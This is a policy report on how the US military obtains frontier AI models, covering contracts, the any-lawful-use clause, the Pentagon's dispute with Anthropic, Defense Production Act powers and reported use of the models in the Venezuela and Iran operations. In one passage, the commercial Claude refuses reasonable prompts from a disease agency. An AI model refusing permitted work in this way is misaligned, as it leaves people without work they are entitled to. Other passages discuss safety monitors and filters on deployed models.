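# Wartime government access to frontier AI and why AI developers seek state protection

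## What armed forces and AI developers need from each other

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, train nearly all of them. The armed forces use these models in war and in ordinary office work, but the developers own them. A government that wants access therefore has to buy it, order developers to provide it, or penalize them for refusing. A government can also offer developers things no other customer can, such as protection from lawsuits or favorable rules for the whole industry.

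Most frontier models are large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as systems that developers train on massive datasets to find patterns in language, and that then produce text and actions resembling a person's. With access to tools, such as a browser or a database, a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task without step-by-step direction. Its output can diverge from what its developers intended, and this is more likely when nobody is supervising it closely. Because the technology is so general, an analyst sorting foreign intelligence and a clerk summarizing email may be using close variants of the same product.

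### Why private companies hold the capability

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the history of nuclear technology, which took a different route from AI. Academics in Europe supplied the first ideas, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and about a decade later the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way for private companies to run civilian power plants. The state held the dangerous capability first and decided when to let companies in. With AI, companies have led from early on, while researchers are still finding out what the technology can do.

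*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws the same contrast with space exploration and telecommunications. Telecommunications fits the contrast less well, because a private company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network under close regulation. That arrangement may be the more useful precedent for AI.

Money explains part of the difference. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives estimated training costs of about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, helped pay by buying stakes in the developers. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic.

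Still, half a billion dollars is not much for a department that buys nuclear submarines, and the government is short of things other than money. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, says there was "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defense needs. It blames mostly missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement. For scale, it mentions a single $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were then discussing. The paper also argues for a bigger AI effort at the national laboratories, which gave its writers a reason to describe the gap starkly, but the military's reliance on commercial models fits their account.

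Grogan thinks the companies' leverage is already weakening. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. In Grogan's view, these open-weight models have caught up with the frontier. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Grogan adds that a government that holds the weights need not worry about a vendor changing its policy.

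The point about control seems right, but the point about parity is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's request for the newest models within weeks of their release. A free model even a few months behind would not meet that standard. The leading open reasoning models, as Grogan notes, also come mostly from Chinese institutions, which makes them awkward to rely on for American war planning.

### What each side wants

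Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out what the military wants, starting with capability, in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) on January 9, 2026. (The Department of Defense has used this name since September 2025.) He told the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He wanted three million civilian and military personnel to have the models, at every level of classification.

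The secrecy of classified work shuts out AI developers as well as enemies. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot directly see how the military uses its model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there.

The military also wants priority access to computing power, which is scarce, so that a commander in a crisis does not have to wait behind the paying customers who use the same data centers. Hegseth promised substantial spending on access to computing and planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment already going into the sector.

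Reliability means that the model gives sound answers and that its supply is not interrupted. To protect the supply, Hegseth required modular systems, in which the department can replace one supplier's component with another's. He was less strict about the soundness of the answers, writing in the memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people intend. Gertz and Kilcrease expected government buyers to be more risk-averse than consumers, and so to reward safer products, but Hegseth's statement suggests otherwise.

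Armed forces also want freedom in how they use a model. Developers can forbid certain uses in their contracts, through terms called usage restrictions. Hegseth wanted models without such limits on lawful military work, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. Changing contracts doesn't remove every limit, because developers also train their models to decline some requests. The military has tried to reduce these refusals too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The report draws on records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

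Developers want revenue in return, among other things. Gertz and Kilcrease list government as one of four markets for AI companies, along with businesses, consumers and the company's own internal use. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Seven months later, according to Grogan, investors valued the company at $380 billion, so the agreement's maximum value was about 0.05 percent of the company's. The comparison is crude because a valuation is not income, and one government contract can lead to others. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the central federal purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. Even so, contract revenue so far seems too small to explain by itself why developers would care much about the relationship.

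The other benefits are forms of state protection, which shields a company from lawsuits, regulation, financial failure or competitors. Legal shelter can include indemnification, a government's promise to pay damages that a contractor would otherwise owe. Favorable rules can come through preemption, in which federal law displaces stricter state law. Capital can mean loans and subsidies, or just investors' belief that the government would not let the company collapse. CNAS warned that the government would have less power over an AI provider that became "too big to fail".

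American developers would also profit if the government limited Chinese firms' access to the American AI market, whatever its motive. Gertz and Kilcrease recommended such limits where the security risks justify them. Hastings-Woodhouse, citing research by the RAND Corporation, writes that private companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. Some executives may also think it right to equip their country's military, though this motive is hard to distinguish from the commercial ones because both lead to the same contracts.

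### The exchange and its hazards

In the basic exchange, the developer gives the government access to its models in return for money and protection. Instead of paying, a government can threaten to shut a company out of government business or to compel it to deliver under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put national defense orders first. Hegseth made both threats to Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to drop its last two usage restrictions. A developer that gives in may get nothing except the end of the threat, yet the resulting contract can look just like a willing sale to outsiders.

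Both sides have reasonable arguments. Officials argue that an elected government is accountable for how a war is fought, and that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. Developers reply that they know best where their models fail, that a seller may decline to supply a product for uses where the product is unsafe, and that an unhappy customer can buy from another company.

Going elsewhere gets harder with time, which creates a risk of hold-up, where one party demands better terms after the other has come to depend on it. An example is a builder who tears out a family's kitchen and then asks for more money to finish the job. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Six months after the department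 had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, Michael said the move of classified work to other suppliers was about 90 percent complete. He had good reason to describe the switch as going well, but if the figure is accurate, it suggests that the dependence was slow to undo but far from permanent.

Developers can also be subject to hold-up. A company that has spent 18 months getting a clearance and built special models for national security users cannot easily recover that investment from other customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its clearance while the company's usage restrictions were in force, and later asked the company to remove them. The government would reply that it was negotiating a new deployment, and that a buyer may set new terms for a new purchase.

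A slower hazard is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. For example, a town's taxi licensing board made up of taxi owners might conclude every year that the town has enough taxis, without anyone taking a bribe. Officials who depend on a few AI developers for military tools, and for advice on how those tools work, may likewise come to see the developers' interests as the nation's.

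### The main actors

The president can direct every federal agency to use a product or stop using it, and holds the powers of the Defense Production Act. The Department of War is the largest military buyer. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and the department also chose Google, OpenAI and xAI that month (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department also runs GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to its staff. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Intelligence agencies are also customers, and both they and the defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024.

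Congress provides the money, writes procurement law and can override state law. Courts decide whether officials have stayed within their powers, and they sometimes disagree. In August 2026 a district judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk in a parallel case (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

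AI developers rarely act alone commercially. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent them computing power and own stakes in them, so a cloud company can profit from a developer's success as both supplier and shareholder. Google holds a stake in Anthropic even though it trains its own frontier models. Other companies, called integrators, build developers' models into working military software. The best known is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System ran on Claude until the Pentagon ordered a change. When an integrator supplies the software, soldiers deal with the integrator, and the developer may know little about what its model is doing.

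### What counts as wartime

American law has no single condition that defines wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* lists 11 declarations of war in five wars as of April 2014, the last against Romania in June 1942. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without declaring war. Several other legal conditions can be in effect whether or not American forces are fighting.

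| Condition | Who brings it about | Main effect in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Declared war | Congress and the president, by a signed act | Automatically triggers many standby powers |
| Authorization to use force | Congress and the president, by a signed act | Permits the fighting; appears to trigger no standby powers automatically |
| Undeclared hostilities | The president, by sending in forces | Starts the reporting and withdrawal deadlines of the War Powers Resolution |
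| National emergency | Usually the president, by declaration | Opens powers that Congress wrote for emergencies |

Standby powers are statutes that take effect only when one of these conditions arises. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 250 of them in 2014, covering matters such as foreign trade, transportation and manufacturing. Most do not expressly require a declaration of war, so an emergency declaration or the existence of a state of war is enough. However, courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean a formally declared war, and in two cases Congress responded by amending the law.

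The War Powers Resolution of 1973 covers undeclared fighting. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that a president has 48 hours to report that forces have entered hostilities and generally 60 days to end their involvement unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. Congress did not define "hostilities", but the House report on the measure used the word broadly to include confrontations in which no shots had been fired but armed conflict was a clear and present danger.

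The limits are weaker in practice than on paper. In June 2026 the Senate joined the House in directing President Trump to end the war with Iran or seek authorization for it. It was the first time both chambers had approved such a directive under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). But the measure lacked the force of law, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (Outside the Beltway, 2026).

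These categories matter less for access to AI than one might expect. The government can sign a contract, place a priority order under the Defense Production Act or exclude a supplier on security grounds in peacetime as well as in war, and a vote to end hostilities would not cancel any of these measures. Hegseth used the phrase "wartime footing" in his memorandum before the fighting with Iran began.

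Actual fighting seems to change how judges weigh a dispute. In April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Congress had neither declared nor authorized that conflict, and the judges' reasoning did not depend on whether it had.

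## How militaries get frontier AI by contract, and what they have used it for in war

The US military has so far obtained its frontier models through contracts. Officials also have to clear the company for secret projects and approve the cloud that runs the model, and someone usually has to fit the model into software that soldiers already use. The best documented case is Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, because the company and the government agreed on most of its history in court.

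### From the award to a classified network

The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were each worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025). They paid for prototypes of tools for tasks ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, shows that the companies agreed to supply their best models, brief officials on where the technology was heading and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions.

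The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models. The Pentagon reasoned that developers know the most about what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. Both points can be true, so the government has reason to run its own tests as well.

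The military used Claude before Anthropic had its own award. According to the undisputed facts in an August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's agreement for up to $200 million came a month later.

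Impact levels rate cloud services by how sensitive the data they may hold is. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 is above Level 6.

A separate government model is useful because the commercial one refuses requests that are reasonable from an official. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A disease agency presumably has good reasons to ask things that would look alarming from an anonymous member of the public. The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

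An integrator such as Palantir then builds the model into its own software. Anthropic's platform partners were the ones that agreed to its usage policy. Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude, and argued that Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor" permitted it.

Most military users use these models for unclassified office work. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach, though a user count does not measure how much the tools help. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and that its users could not build agents.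 But the Pentagon has announced that users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official and the Pentagon may have meant different things by "agents".

### Testing, and access before release

Claude models do not change after delivery. To update one, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. Each time, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations before they approve the model for operations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier baselines and human answers. The district court found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work and only responds to feedback and requests.

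Tests like these show how a model behaves on the prompts somebody thought to try, and they take time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. That goal may be realistic, because approving a supplier's next model probably takes less time than approving a new supplier, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected test result. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

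In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write standard testing methods for national security AI and asked for plans for a dedicated test range (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

None of these rules requires a developer to show the government a model before release. Hegseth's 30-day period begins only when the model is released to the public. Early access has mostly depended on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements allowed the institute to examine major new models before and after release.

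The government got access to Anthropic's Mythos model even during its dispute with the company. Before making Mythos available outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on it, and later gave government partners access. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, a program for using the model in cyber defense. News reports that the district court cited said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos around the middle of that month, less than two months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

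Officials want this access because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a few weeks' notice gives agencies time to patch their systems. Developers get criticism from people with classified knowledge of what adversaries are trying, and probably some goodwill. In his June memorandum, Trump also offered threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and other support to "willing private-sector companies" that want to secure their models. The drawback for developers is that officials learn about their unreleased products and may come to expect access as a right, though it began as a favor.

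### What a developer can see and stop

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov. A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Once a model is running, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.

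Anthropic's practical influence therefore comes before it delivers a model. It can train the model to decline certain tasks, negotiate restrictions, or refuse to supply the next version. After delivery, it relies on the customer to keep the agreement and would have trouble detecting a breach. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so.

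By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified service that runs only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI can update them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff, and contract documents that The Intercept obtained allow those engineers to be deployed to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits.

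If that description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. That is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, in which Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon may have approved OpenAI's controls in advance. The February 27 contract has a "System Oversight" section that might show whether it did, but the government redacted all of it.

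### The any-lawful-use clause

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that to put Claude on GenAI.mil, it would have to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand a general rule in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, with a deadline of July 8. Because the rule covers every contract for AI services, it applies to integrators as well as developers.

The clause removes private limits but leaves public ones in place, including statutes, the Constitution and the department's own policies. The department can rewrite those policies without asking Congress, including Directive 3000.09, which contains the main rules on autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that.

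Officials defend the clause on practical as well as democratic grounds. They say a commander who uses several models cannot keep track of each company's rules during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing laws without AI in mind. For example, an agency can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Piecing together the lives of thousands of people from such records would once have taken a large staff, but a model can do much of that work quickly and cheaply, which removes the slowness that made the practice tolerable.

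The government seems to have the stronger argument about who should decide during an operation, and Anthropic the stronger one about gaps in the law. But a restriction with no exceptions would not require anyone to call a company, so delay is mainly an objection to case-by-case approval. The remaining disagreement is over whether a seller may rule out a lawful use in advance.

### What the other developers accepted

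OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the system.

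OpenAI says later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control gives no date, so if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some weapon, the contract's limit might disappear too.

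The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon has to carry its model on board, which a cloud-only service rules out. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a connected weapon, which could receive targets picked by a model in a data center.

How readily the model may refuse is also in dispute. OpenAI told Biddle that the document requesting "minimal refusal rates" was an early draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

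Google's late April 2026 agreement amended an earlier deal to cover classified data. According to Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, which repeats the main terms first reported by The Information, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause stating that, without appropriate human oversight, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

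The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this phrase has no legal weight. If he is right, a use that the phrase appears to forbid would be unwelcome to Google but would not breach the contract. Google says it remains committed to the principle. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the terms as more permissive than OpenAI's, and the difference over who controls the safety filters supports that description.

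Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar any-lawful-purpose terms, but no contract text from their classified deals is public. The latest official list, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 1, 2026), names eight suppliers to the Pentagon's Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Several of the eight are better known for chips or cloud services than for frontier models, so the military has fewer than eight real alternatives for frontier AI.

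| Company | Permitted use | Known limits on weapons and surveillance | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov, through partners) | Uses within its usage policy | Bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains the model but has no access after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Bans intentional domestic surveillance; bans independent direction of weapons where the rules require human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
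| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must help adjust them on request |
| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Any lawful purpose, by press accounts | No public text | No public text |
| Reflection, Oracle | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's words | No public text | No public text |

Anthropic is missing from the Pentagon's list because it refused the clause, and the government then excluded it as a supply-chain risk. The litigation continues. Seventeen former officials asked the D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider its ruling (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

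### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The model's role is unknown. It could have helped choose a landing site or summarized documents.

The court record may refer to the same operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation, and Michael later cited this as evidence of hostility. The order names neither the operation nor the vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection to the use, so the operation cannot have been the war on Iran, which began on February 28. Press accounts have linked the exchange to the Maduro raid. The record does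 not show whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. He had given the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's products, so its models were still in place. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification".

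Maven, the system at the center of the campaign, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. Palantir's version combines satellite pictures, intelligence reports and other data, and helps staff select targets and match weapons to them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This pace suggests that staff had little time to reconsider strikes, though individual targets could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared some targets long before.

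On the first day of the war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an Outlook India report from September.

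Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His answer is consistent with the deployment that the district court described, in which Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. The Pentagon and its contractors presumably hold any logs.

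There is fairly good evidence that Maven included Claude when the war began. Central Command used Claude to identify targets, according to a press report, but the government has not publicly documented this. No public evidence shows that Claude had a part in choosing the school. Maven also contains older image-recognition software and ordinary databases, so even proof that Maven proposed the target would not show that a language model did.

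Outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster without AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on old maps. AI could make such errors more common by letting a military act on its files faster than people can check them, or less common if someone used it to look for outdated entries. The investigation will need to establish which of these happened in Iran. Senator Warren's office complained in July that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

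Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April. In September Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers "months ago". He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael did not compare the models' accuracy in the remarks that Vincent reported.

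## How the law can force a developer to supply its models

If a developer refuses to sign a contract, the government's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and direct where goods and services go. Congress was thinking of steel mills and tank factories, and no court has decided how either power applies to an AI model's terms of use or its training.

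The Defense Production Act seems to cover AI in some form. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that President Biden used it to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Biden relied on Title VII, which covers gathering information, and Republicans still called his use of the Act overreach. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, he probably meant Title I, which lets the government make a company deliver something. Biden's order, since rescinded, makes it harder to argue that AI is outside the Act, but it doesn't settle how much the government can demand.

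### A priority order, step by step

A priority order is a purchase order with a rating attached. Under the Act and the Commerce Department's regulations, it works like this:

1. The Secretary of War determines in writing that a program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.
2. A contracting officer places an order under that program and gives it a rating. Commerce runs the rating system for most industrial goods and services, and has delegated this step to the Pentagon. A "DO" order goes ahead of all unrated orders. A "DX" order, which Pentagon leaders reserve for the most urgent programs, goes ahead of DO orders too.
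3. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or 10 for a DX order. It normally has to accept.
4. The company rearranges its other work to deliver on time, and places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs.
5. If the company willfully disobeys, a court can impose a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government can also seek an injunction, and defying one risks much larger fines for contempt.

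Most rated orders are routine. The Pentagon has in the past estimated that it rates about 300,000 orders a year, and few cause disputes. The company still gets paid, and the Act gives it a defense if another customer sues over a resulting delay.

The regulations also let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't or can't accept its usual sales and payment terms, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. A company may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. This last ground for refusal could matter to developers that keep their strongest models in-house.

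These protections are weaker than they look, because Commerce can direct otherwise. Another department of the same administration could therefore remove them, and a company that had relied on them would then have to argue that the statute itself doesn't authorize the order.

### The allocation power

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it can perform, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. An official can use a priority order to move one purchase ahead of a company's other orders, or an allocation order to decide how the company divides its output or capacity. For instance, an allocation order could tell a cloud provider to reserve part of its data centers for defense work.

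The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, notes that Trump and Biden used it during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies. Otherwise it has hardly been used since Korea, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. He described its broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

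Commerce's regulations are narrower than the statute. As a matter of policy, they reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't secure enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. This policy fits a shortage of computing power well, but it fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic poorly, because that dispute was over contract terms rather than a shortage of Claude.

### Serving the government first

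The mildest demand the government can make is to receive the same product as other customers, but before them. For example, the Pentagon might need a developer's data centers for a week during a crisis, and businesses that use the same model would have to wait. The text of Title I plainly supports such a demand. Rozenshtein calls the power well established and says the government regularly uses it for software and IT services.

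A developer could contest the details of an order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It could also argue that an unreleased model is not something it supplies, though a limited release weakens that argument. After giving outside partners access to Mythos, for instance, Anthropic would have had trouble claiming that it made the model only for itself.

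But priority does little to determine what the customer may do with the product. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon already had Claude running on its networks and wanted the right to use it differently.

### Dropping the usage restrictions

The government argues that a model without usage restrictions is the same product on different contract terms, because its weights and capabilities are unchanged. It can cite the allocation clause, under which the president sets the conditions. It could also have the Commerce Department remove the company's right to insist on its regular terms.

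Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no one Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would then be ordering a service the company doesn't perform. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think the Act can compel a company to supply things it doesn't ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it didn't.

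Both sides can cite Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. The company had already loosened its usage policy for national security customers, so its terms were evidently negotiable. But it kept the last two restrictions even for its most favored government customer, which makes them look like established terms.

A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive branch exercise powers of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A developer would argue that deciding how the military may use AI is such a power, and that a 1950 clause about allocating materials doesn't clearly authorize it.

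The government can reasonably reply that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act precisely so that presidents could direct private industry. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the major questions doctrine shouldn't apply in national security cases, though he dissented in the tariff case. The doctrine therefore seems weakest against a demand for priority and stronger the further a demand moves from an existing product.

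Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right if a court looks only at the statute. The regulations help the developer more, but officials could change or waive them, so they would do little to protect it from a determined administration.

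Winning this argument would give the Pentagon permission to use Claude Gov without the restrictions, which may be less than it wants. The restrictions were legal promises rather than technical barriers, so removing them would not make the model perform any task that its training leads it to refuse.

### Retraining the model without its safeguards

The most severe demand would be an order for the developer to train those refusals out of the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a shorter contract. Even a routine update to Claude means training a new model, which helps Anthropic's case.

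The government could also argue from the Act's text. The Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item, and officials could say that retraining a model fits that definition. They could add that Anthropic did similar work when it built Claude Gov to refuse fewer reasonable requests. Anthropic would reply that it did that work by choice, and that removing its remaining safeguards differs from reducing mistaken refusals.

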